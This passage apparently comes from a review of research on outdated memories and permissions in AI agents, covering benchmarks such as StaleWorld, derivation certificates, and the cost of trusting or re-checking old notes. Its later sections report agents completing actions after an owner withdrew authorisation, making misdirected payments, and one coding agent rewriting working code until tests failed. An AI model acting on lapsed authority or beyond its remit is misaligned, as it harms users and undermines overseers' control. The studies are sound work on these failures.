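People seldom tell an assistant what their habits depend on, so an agent often has no links to follow. Chao and colleagues built a system called CUPMem that looks for affected memories whenever new information arrives. It sorts memories into ten areas of life, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport". It would handle the broken leg in four steps:

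1. It files the injury under health and mobility.
2. It predicts which other areas the injury could affect, here routine and transport. It collects the active memories from those areas, plus a limited number from elsewhere.
3. A language model decides whether to keep each memory, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. "The user cycles to work" becomes stale, and the user's present way of commuting becomes unknown.
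4. When the user asks a question, CUPMem checks what the question takes for granted and uses only active memories as facts about the present.

With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% on *STALE*, while the model alone scored 8.7%. It resisted outdated premises in 78% of co-referential cases and 75% of propagated cases, but acted on the change unprompted in only 32% and 43% of them, respectively. It cost about $0.37 per scenario, whereas LightMem cost $0.02. Chao and colleagues chose the fixed list of areas of life without using the benchmark's cases, but it may still miss information that matters to other users.

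A memory in an area that a change could affect doesn't necessarily depend on that change. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test each possible link between a premise and a conclusion by asking whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. Their system, StateGraph, withdraws a conclusion only if the answer is no and it can find no independent support. Suppose an agent believes that a 3 p.m. review on Friday is possible because the user is free that afternoon. If the user then mentions a Friday afternoon flight, StateGraph should withdraw that belief and stop the agent from scheduling the review.

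The researchers compared StateGraph with their own version of CUPMem on 50 cases they had written. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the affected memories and withdraws few others. StateGraph scored 82.7 to CUPMem's 75.8 when the affected memory was one link away, and 75.1 to 49.1 when it was three or more links away. But on *STALE*, the two systems were almost level, at 52.0% and 51.7%. CUPMem originally scored 68.0% there, but with a different language model and scoring method.

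An agent can also check a draft answer for outdated assumptions before sending it. A list of weekend outings near Seattle assumes that the user lives there, even if it never says so. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) found that checking only the assumptions a draft stated caught at most 38% of the outdated ones in open-ended answers. Their system, StateAuditor, instead checks the draft against each change in the user's life. Ordinary code confirms that the quoted evidence is in memory and that the new evidence is later than the old.

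StateAuditor scored 73.6% on *STALE* with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. A comparison system with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so most of StateAuditor's score doesn't come from its special checks. None of these methods can detect a change that leaves no evidence in the agent's records.

### Discarding memories that are still true

An agent that withdraws memories too readily will lose good ones. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a travel itinerary. A later conversation about train travel doesn't invalidate the itinerary, but a new destination may invalidate recommendations for the old one. When two memories share a topic, an agent should compare them rather than automatically discard one.

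Murshed found this error in a version of ERASE, a method that retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, ERASE deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts in the test, the system returned neither the old version nor the new one. With a larger model, ERASE ranked the current fact first in 95.3% of cases, so the danger depends heavily on how well the model judges.

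In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) tested six memory systems for both kinds of error. In some episodes, the system received a reliable correction or update and should have changed its memory. Other episodes contained only weak challenges to the memory, such as a rumour or a mistaken statement by the assistant, which the system should have resisted.

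| Memory system | Wrong answers when the memory should change | Wrong answers when it should stay |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Cognee | 25.0% | 11.6% |
| LangMem | 36.6% | 33.0% |
| Graphiti | 41.1% | 33.9% |
| MemoryOS | 45.5% | 33.9% |
| Mem0 | 71.4% | 45.5% |

Five of the six systems did worse when the memory should change. The right-hand column overstates how often they discarded good memories, because it counts every wrong answer in those episodes, including answers about where information came from. The systems scored only 17.7% to 64.5% on such questions. An agent that doesn't know whether a claim came from the user or a rumour has little basis for deciding whether to accept it.

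Some of the episodes also rest on the assumption that a fact the user has confirmed many times should be harder to overwrite. That makes sense when the new information is a rumour that the fact was never true, but less sense when it is a report that the fact has recently changed.

Telling an agent to be more careful with its memories doesn't solve the problem. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. With the full conversation in its context, the model did 31.6% better on questions where a memory conflicted with objective evidence. But the same instruction lowered its scores by 13% to 21% on questions where it should have used the user's preferences.

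Keeping old records makes both kinds of mistake easier to correct. In the PACMI test, a method that rewrote memories in place correctly answered 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI, which kept the old text and changed its state, correctly answered all of them. An agent that marks "the user cycles to work" as out of date instead of deleting it can reactivate the memory when the user mentions riding to the office after the leg has healed.

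## What should an agent do when nothing announces a change?

An agent can infer that a user has stopped cycling if the user mentions a broken leg. But if someone edits a contact list while the agent is paused, the agent may receive no message, error or new version number. This is a silent change, and the agent can discover it only by checking the list again. Checking takes time and money, so the agent needs a way to decide when to check.

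### A test with silent changes

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) introduces StaleWorld, a benchmark that measures the damage from silent changes. It contains 787 tasks in simulated apps for music, payments, email, contacts and notes. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a friend back for dinner and gives a phone number. The agent looks up the number, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and stores the account in its memory. If the number later passes to someone else, an agent that reuses the stored account will pay the wrong person.

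The agent gets each task in six separate sessions. In one version of the world, nothing changes. In the other, after the third session, the researchers alter a record that determines the right answer. In both versions, the agent sees only the request and a description of the apps' functions.

Running both versions lets the researchers separate the effect of the change from other effects, such as improvement with practice. They use a measure called difference-in-differences:

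effect = (success after − success before, in the changed world) − (success after − success before, in the unchanged world).

"Before" means the first three sessions and "after" the last three. For an agent with ordinary retrieval memory, the result on the 700 main tasks was

(0.184 − 0.784) − (0.834 − 0.786) = −0.648.

In the unchanged world, the agent improved by about five percentage points because it could reuse its notes. A simple before-and-after comparison would have left out this gain and shown damage of 60 points instead of 65.

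In the last three sessions, the agent with retrieval memory succeeded 83.4% of the time if the world had stayed the same and 18.4% if it had changed. For an agent without memory, which solved every task from scratch, the success rate fell only from 72.4% to 68.9%. The agent with retrieval memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as misdirected payments, in 849 sessions, while the agent without memory took one.

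The agent with retrieval memory misdirected payments, but a developer who looked only at success rates would have chosen it. On the tasks that required an action, it succeeded in 43% of sessions after the change, compared with 37% for the agent without memory.

In the changed world, the researchers altered a decisive record in every task, so the results measure how harmful a relevant change is but not how often one happens. The main results also come from a single model with 27 billion parameters.

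### Storing the facts behind an answer

Ren and Zhang's remedy is to store each answer with a "derivation certificate", a short list of lookups and the results that justified the answer. The idea comes from truth maintenance, but Doyle's program had to be told that a premise had failed. Here the software checks the premises itself:

1. After the agent solves a task, the software stores the answer, or the target of the action, with its certificate. For the dinner payment, the certificate records which contact has the phone number and which account belongs to that contact.
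2. When a similar request arrives, the software checks that the stored answer follows from the facts in its own certificate. This catches a planted answer that contradicts those facts.
3. It repeats the lookups on the live data and compares the results with the stored ones.
4. If they all match, the agent gives the stored answer or acts on the stored target.
5. If any result differs, the agent solves the task again and stores a new certificate.

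Steps 2 and 3 don't call a language model, so they use few resources. The table compares the three approaches in the last three sessions. Resource use is the sum of one unit per app call, five per language model call and one per thousand tokens.

| Memory | Success, unchanged world | Success, changed world | Actions on the wrong target | Cost per success, changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.724 | 0.689 | 1 | 219 |
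| Ordinary retrieval | 0.834 | 0.184 | 143 | 379 |
| Certificates | 0.807 | 0.706 | 1 | 163 |

Certificates mainly save money compared with having no memory. They improve success after a change only slightly, and in the first session after the change, the agent with certificates did worse than the agent without memory (0.657 against 0.701). It then overtook the agent without memory because it could reuse its new notes.

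The checks rejected all 537 outdated certificates in the first session after the change, and none of 3,271 certificates when the researchers altered only unrelated records. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the certificates by hand for each kind of task and confirmed in advance that the certificates would catch the planned changes.

A test with 87 unfamiliar tasks, for which the language model had to write its own checks, is a better guide to ordinary use. The model wrote usable checks for 54 tasks, and these caught 34 of 37 outdated notes in the first session after the change. The success rate after the change was 0.559, about the same as without memory (0.552) and well above that with retrieval (0.368).

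Certificates can also miss changes to facts they don't record. Suppose a user asks for the most-played song in a library. A certificate designed for quick checking records which songs the library contains and the play counts of the top three. If the song in fiftieth place jumps to first, those facts can all stay the same, and the quick check doesn't recompute the ranking for the whole library. Ren and Zhang created 18 changes of this kind, and the quick check missed every one. A full scan caught all 18 but needed 27.6 lookups on average instead of 8.8. That was still much less work than solving the task again, which took 85 to 150 units.

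### When to trust, check or redo

An agent with an old note can trust it, check it, or ignore it and redo the work. Let p be the probability that the note has become false, and L the loss from acting on a false note, measured in units of effort. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of effort and always gives the right result, and redoing the work takes 10.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Trust the note | pL |
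| Check it, and redo the work if it is false | 1 + 10p |
| Redo the work without checking | 10 |

Checking beats trusting when 1 + 10p < pL, which means

p > 1 / (L − 10).

If L = 100, the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. If a fact has a 2% chance of changing each month, the probability that it has changed reaches this threshold after about 17 days (solving 1 − 0.98ᵗ = 0.011 gives t ≈ 0.55 months).

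The time an agent can safely go without checking depends heavily on both the loss and the change rate:

| Loss from acting on a false note | Threshold for p | At 0.2% a month | At 2% a month | At 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 4.4 years | 5.2 months | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.1% | 5.6 months | 17 days | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 15 days | 1.5 days | 3 hours |

If the loss is 10 or less, checking never pays, because acting on a false note costs no more than redoing the work.

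Assuming a 2% chance each month that the approver changes, the invoice agent should put the probability of a change during its 184-day pause at about 11%. That is ten times the threshold for L = 100, so the agent should look up the current approver before sending an invoice, even if nobody has written to it about Malik.

Checking is better than redoing when 1 + 10p < 10, so the agent should skip the check only if p is above 90%. This assumes that checking takes much less effort than redoing, which isn't always true. In a separate simulation by Ren and Zhang, checking a note that depended on a single fact took about half as much effort as redoing the work. For questions that depended on many records, such as totals, checking every record took as much effort as starting again.

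The calculation changes if checks can miss something. If a check misses a fraction m of changes, its expected cost becomes

1 + p × [10(1 − m) + mL].

With L = 1,000 and m = 0.1, this is 1 + 109p, so redoing the work is better once p exceeds about 8%. At 2% a month, p reaches that level in a little over four months. After a long pause, an agent should therefore check more thoroughly or start again if a mistake would be very serious. But redoing the work can also go wrong. The agent without memory in StaleWorld failed more than a quarter of the time even when nothing changed, and confirming a correct old answer avoids that risk.

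### Fixed expiry times

A simpler policy is to discard every note after a fixed time. This makes sense if the agent cannot check a note and must either trust it or redo the work. Redoing the work is then better when pL > 10. For L = 100 and a change rate of 2% a month, the note should expire after about five months.

A single expiry time for all notes works less well. If it is short, the agent keeps redoing work whose result is still good. If it is long, the agent keeps using false notes until they expire. Ren and Zhang measured both effects in sequences of ten sessions, in which relevant changes came at irregular times:

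| Policy | Success after a relevant change | Cost per success over all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Notes never expire | 0.120 | 88 |
| Notes expire after two sessions | 0.696 | 113 |
| Notes expire after three sessions | 0.701 | 99 |
| Notes expire after four sessions | 0.658 | 91 |
| Certificates with added repair | 0.891 | 59 |

The last row doesn't isolate the benefit of certificates, because the software in that version also identified the changed facts for the agent and replayed the steps of earlier actions, which avoided many calls to the language model.

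An expiry time can also depend on the present state of the world. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied automatic control systems in which a checker approves each action before the system carries it out. Eight simulator steps after a check, the right verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in one system and 48.4% in another, so the age of a check alone was a poor guide to whether its verdict was still right.

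Their method estimates how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to a safety limit by the recent speed of change. Suppose an action is acceptable while a network loses less than 10% of its data. If the loss is now 4% and has been changing by about one percentage point per step, the approval should last about six steps. The method blocks any action that would happen after that.

This rule reduced the share of correct approvals that had expired after eight steps from between 3.4% and 24.7%, depending on the system, to at most 1.8%. Part of the improvement may come from blocking more actions, although performance didn't suffer in the one system where the researchers examined this tradeoff. A sudden jump can still invalidate an approval early. The method also needs a quantity that moves toward a limit, such as spending against a budget. For a fact like who approves payments, the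 agent has to rely on a change rate.

### Changes between the check and the action

A successful check shows that a fact was true at the time of the check. StaleWorld doesn't include changes during a session, but they do happen in practice. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, point out that fresher evidence can't remove this risk. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, then

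P(the fact is still true at the time of the action) ≤ e^(−λ × time between decision and action).

In their example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for a dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that it will cut the power to the restaurant's district that evening. The choice was right when the assistant made it. If such disruptions arose at a rate of 1% an hour, the plan would have only a 93% chance of still working at dinner time, even if the assistant had perfect information at 13:05.

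The assistant can check again shortly before it is too late to change the plan. If someone announces the disruption, software can also bring the news to the assistant. Merimi and colleagues had a model write down, at the time of each decision, which events would spoil the plan. Matching news against these descriptions found 92% of the decisive items, compared with 62% for matching against the decision itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made the right final choice in 91% of cases, but Qwen3-235B did so in only 64%. Even when given exactly the relevant news, the Qwen model abandoned every plan whose related disruption would be over before the activity began.

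For gaps of seconds, programmers have several ordinary defences:

- **An atomic operation** combines the check and the action into one step that nothing can interrupt.
- **A lock** stops others from changing a record until the agent has finished with it.
- **A conditional write** includes the version number that the agent last saw. The service refuses the write if the record now has a different version.

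In *Mind the Gap*, 56 of 66 office-type tasks required an agent to read something and later act as if it were unchanged. Combining the read and the action into one tool, along with other measures, cut the average gap between them from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. A record can still change during the shorter gap unless the service that stores it checks it and writes to it in a single step.

Waiting for a person to approve an action can stretch the gap to hours or days. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that has spent nine credits and has room for one more purchase. While one agent's purchase waits for human review, another agent makes a purchase that uses up the budget. If the software relies on the first approval, total spending reaches eleven credits. The software should therefore check the budget again after the human approves.

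### Permissions that have expired or been withdrawn

Some permissions expire at a set time. A web service may issue a download link or an access token that works for ten minutes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks with such items, using a simulated clock. The agent had to use each item before it expired and copy it exactly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs. Most of the tasks combined the two requirements, so this figure doesn't measure only how well the model handled time.

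The researchers also let GPT-5.1 retry 42 failed runs after telling it what had gone wrong. This helped a little with copying errors but not with lateness, since the feedback that it had waited too long didn't include what to do next. They suggest giving agents machine-readable expiry times. Ordinary code could then refuse to use an expired token or request a new one.

A person can also withdraw a permission without telling the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works the survey covers deal with authority.

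Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what agents do when an owner withdraws approval, or changes a condition it depends on, while they are working. Their instructions allowed an action only if the approval and its conditions still held. The table shows how often the agents completed an action that was no longer authorised:

| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
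|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's filters refused some requests.) In the first column, the agents had no way to discover many of the changes, so those failures aren't evidence of carelessness. The last column is more worrying because it shows that giving an agent a way to check is not enough. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12 and Qwen in none.

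Ordinary defences against changed records can fail here too. If a manager withdraws an agent's permission to edit a ticket, the ticket's version number stays the same, so a write conditional on that number still succeeds. Checking the permission just before the write catches an earlier withdrawal but misses one made between the check and the write.

Santos-Grueiro's solution checks the permission as part of the write. If separate services manage permissions and tickets, the permission service issues a short-lived permit for that exact action, and the ticket service uses up the permit when it makes the change. This stopped every unauthorised write in the test and added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that takes about 50 milliseconds.

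Tests of whether an agent completes its task can miss this problem. In another experiment, four models were run three times each, and in every run they changed customers' accounts after permission to do so had ended. The benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final state of the database.

An agent's memory system may also return an old rule even after marking it as revoked. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement in each scenario. One revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two systems, one of them in a non-default setting, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario.

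Agents using those two systems took the action the new policy prohibited in 43.1% of trials. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was superseded. Filtering out revoked records before the agent saw them reduced the rate to zero. But a filter works only if records are marked as revoked, and when the researchers supplied the change as ordinary text, three of the five systems never recorded a revocation.

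### Old instructions that describe the past

An instruction can go out of date even if nobody withdraws it. Programmers often keep a file of instructions for coding agents, with lines such as "Use print() for progress messages". If the team later switches to a different method and forgets to edit the file, the line still reads as a command, although it describes how the code used to be written.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) created 40 small projects whose instruction files conflicted with the existing code, and had two coding agents add a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those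 runs.

Agents probably give an outdated instruction file priority over the current code because of a defence against forged commands. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over text that they read through tools, and the file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it through a tool.

Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions that told the agents to follow the existing code if it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the tests passed.

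In every project, however, the file was the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code, the same sentence would make agents continue the old practice. It also shouldn't apply to real rules. "Run the tests before you commit" is an instruction, and untested commits don't show that it has lapsed. Although an agent can check a description against the current code, it needs someone with authority over the project to confirm whether a rule still applies.
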